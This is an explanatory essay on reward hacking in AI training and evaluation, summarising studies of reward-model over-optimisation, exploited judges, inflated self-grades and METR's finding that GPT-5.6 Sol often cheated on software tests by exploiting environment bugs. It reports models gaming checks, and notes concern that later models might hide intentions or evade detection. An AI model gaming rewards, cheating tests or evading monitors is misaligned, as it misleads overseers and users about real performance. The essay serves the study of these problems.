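Suppose bin crews leave the lid open after emptying a bin, so an open lid is good evidence that they emptied it. If the council starts paying a bonus for every open lid, some crews may open lids without emptying the bins. Researchers call similar behaviour in AI systems reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward.

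Popper similarly required a new theory to be independently testable, meaning that it should have testable consequences beyond the facts it was designed to explain. A model trained against a check resembles a theory built to fit known observations, and those observations do not count in the theory's favour under Worrall's rule.

This is compatible with Popper's advice to judge a claim by its content and not its source, because the source affects how much we can learn from a test result, not whether the claim is true. A mathematician can judge a proof by reading every line, without knowing how a model came to write it. But someone who knows only that the proof passed a check needs to know whether training selected it for passing.

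### How far a score can drift from quality

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had one reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human raters, and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimised against an imitation, its score kept rising while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

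For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model's output probabilities from where they started (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at d = e^(α/β). So a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best distance has lost everything it gained, and beyond that it is worse than when it started.

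Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the imitation's score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Larger models gained less from training but over-optimised by similar amounts. The gold model was also a reward model, so the experiments show how the imitation's scores diverge from the gold model's, but not how well the gold model's scores match what people want.

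Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model directly on human preferences. The same formula fitted the results, with GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed a newer law. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. A developer who knew where the gold score would peak could stop training before it fell. But fitting the curve requires gold scores, and a developer with an unlimited supply of them would not need the imitation.

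Selection can have similar effects without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a developer has a model produce N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculated how good that answer will be on average. They assumed that the answers are independent, and that score P and true quality G follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The derivation is short:

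1. The quality of each answer is G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is random and unrelated to the scores.
2. The developer picks an answer by its score alone, so the expected value of Z for that answer is 0.
3. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore ρ times the expected highest score, or roughly ρ√(2 ln N) when N is very large.

The highest score among 100 answers averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.5, the chosen answer's quality averages only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, so half of the apparent improvement isn't real. This check would need about 570 answers to do as well as a perfect check does with 10.

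In this model, quality never falls, although it rises more slowly than the score. Reddy and Karmakar found that real checks did not follow the formula. In one set of artificial programming tasks, a check with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32 per cent of what a perfect check did at N = 4,096. A language-model judge with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 74 per cent at N = 32, because it ranked the best answers well. In a simpler set of tasks, the quality of the chosen programs peaked near N = 512 and had fallen to 0.10 at N = 2,048, where a check that ran the programs reached 0.83. An overall correlation is a poor guide to the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones a developer will use.

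### Evaluating a model with its own reward

Reddy and Karmakar also trained a small language model to write Python programs, using four sources of reward. The first was a deliberately simple reward model that had learned from 1,600 programs they had run. In two other versions they kept updating this reward model on a tenth of the new programs, with either a judge's verdicts or actual test results. The fourth version used the tests themselves as the reward. After 400 training steps the averages were as follows:

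| Source of the reward | Reward received | Score when the programs were run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Reward model, updated with a judge's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model, updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Ranking the four models by training reward exactly reverses their ranking by real performance, so a company that chose by reward would pick the worst one. Similarly, the grandmother's principle looks excellent to anyone who judges it by what the grandmother says. These are single runs of one small model with a weak reward model, so they show how misleading circular evaluation can be, but the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to larger systems.

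Choosing an accurate judge before training may not prevent the problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, using seven judges across 36 main training runs. The six judges they measured on the model's ordinary answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, but in 12 of the runs the model learned to give wrong answers that its judge accepted. When they compared two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one (0.979) in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in one of three.

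A measure called exposure predicted which flaw the model would exploit first better than the judge's acceptance rate did. Exposure is how often the model already produces a certain kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model gives 256 answers per training step. If 2 per cent have one flaw and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, the flaw is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time, but that appears in only 0.4 per cent of answers, is rewarded less than once per step on average. In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs.

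Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. Under the formula for advantage, an undeserved reward counts most when few other answers in the group earn a reward, which may explain why. Repairing the judge one flaw at a time did not help much. In two further runs, the researchers blocked the flaw the model had exploited first, and the model exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

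Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of the flaws to the model's earlier training, because the small model rarely produced them on its own. Without these examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often exploitation happens in ordinary training, but it does show that the judge's accuracy alone cannot rule it out, because the risk also depends on the model being trained.

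### A better judge or better evidence

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a more capable judge can correct rewards that are already too high. It studies AI agents that store their past answers, grade them, and consult them in later tasks. The agents' weights do not change, but a stored grade works like a reward because it affects which answers an agent relies on again. Three models graded their own answers to factual questions and accepted between 31 and 54 per cent of their wrong answers as correct.

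A little algebra shows what a second grader can contribute. Let b be the error in the stored grade and v the error in the second grader's verdict. Moving the grade a fraction α of the way towards the verdict gives a new error of

(1 − α)b + αv

If the second grader makes the same errors as the first, using it to correct the reward leaves the error unchanged, however much weight it gets. If its errors are small and unrelated to the first grader's, the correction can remove most of the error.

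The researchers let several verifiers lower the grades in one agent's memory and measured how closely the corrected grades matched the truth.

| Who corrected the grades | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.22 |
| Average of three judges | 0.27 |
| Strongest single judge | 0.32 |
| Verifier that retrieved outside evidence | 0.81 |
| The known correct answers | 0.97 |

The stronger judge helped slightly and the panel hardly at all, as one would expect of critics whose mistakes are correlated. Looking things up removed most of the inflation, but factual questions suit this remedy unusually well because the answers are already written down. In a separate test on database queries, correcting the grades with a different kind of evidence raised accuracy from 54.0 to 56.9 per cent, while an agent with no memory scored 52.4. The gain is useful but modest, and the study does not cover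 training that changes a model's weights.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an evaluator who had no part in training a model may find it hard to say what the model's successes mean. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

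| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get past the tests, while counting it as failure measures how often the model solves tasks in the permitted way. The second measure may understate what the model could do if it did not cheat. Leaving the attempts out also affects the estimate, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to it.

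METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its tests are unreliable for horizons above 16 hours in any case, because only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. It was looking for a different test, as Popper recommends when a basic statement is in dispute.

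The results do not show that reward hacking in training caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But the cheating weakens the assumption that an outside test is safe from exploitation just because nobody trained on it.

### Guarantees before use, or criticism throughout

A justificationist would say that nobody should train a model on a reward signal without a positive guarantee that the signal is sound. That position is at its strongest here. When Reddy and Karmakar never updated their reward model, the trained model's real performance fell by 90 per cent from its peak while its reward kept rising. A developer can restore a saved copy of a ruined model, but may be unable to undo what an agent has already done outside the laboratory.

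If a proof checker such as Lean's kernel works correctly, no amount of training can produce an invalid proof that it accepts, so a pass is as reliable after training as it was before. Critical rationalists offer nothing with this guarantee, because a check that has only survived criticism may have a flaw that the model will learn to exploit during training.

However, the guarantee covers very little. Reddy and Karmakar point out that nobody can yet turn a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a statement that a program could prove. They also say that settling claims by execution moves trust elsewhere instead of eliminating it, because somebody must still trust the equipment that runs the programs and measures the results. A weaker guarantee, such as high accuracy on a sample, did not stop models from exploiting Lyu and colleagues' judges.

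Anyone who insisted on the strong guarantee could use this kind of training only for proofs and a few similar subjects. Models already do better where automatic checks exist. In November 2026, METR published a newer assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It found continuing gains on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

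The alternative is to use an imperfect signal and keep criticising it with evidence kept out of training. This is closer to Popper's view and suits the problem well because training creates new errors that nobody could have examined beforehand. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, running a tenth of the programs preserved 86 per cent of the performance achieved by running them all.

It is hard to keep test results independent of how a model was chosen. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, tests each on problems that played no part in the reward, and releases the one with the best result. She has then selected for doing well on that test too. Under the assumptions of the best-of-N formula, if the test has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the winner's score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, but its quality will be only about 0.9 above. She needs new tests to find out how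 good the model is, and for now people will have to write most of them. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

Continuing criticism can also miss a problem while it is growing. Reddy and Karmakar expected disagreement between their reward model and the test results to show when exploitation was getting worse, but the disagreement had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with exploitation. The updates repaired much of the damage, but a developer who waited for that signal before making them would have acted too late.

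This approach does not avoid questions about reliability either. Asadolahi and colleagues could tell that the verifier with outside evidence was the good one only because they already knew which answers were correct. Critical rationalists and reliabilists would describe checking verifiers against known answers differently, but both would recommend it. Continuing criticism is the better policy where no proof is available, but it works only if the critic has some access to facts that the reward signal does not capture.

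Developers can also protect a source of criticism by not training on it. OpenAI chose not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so that the model would have less reason to hide its intentions there. METR found it reassuring that the model's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported other misconduct. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.) METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. It adds that evaluators cannot tell whether this has happened from ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
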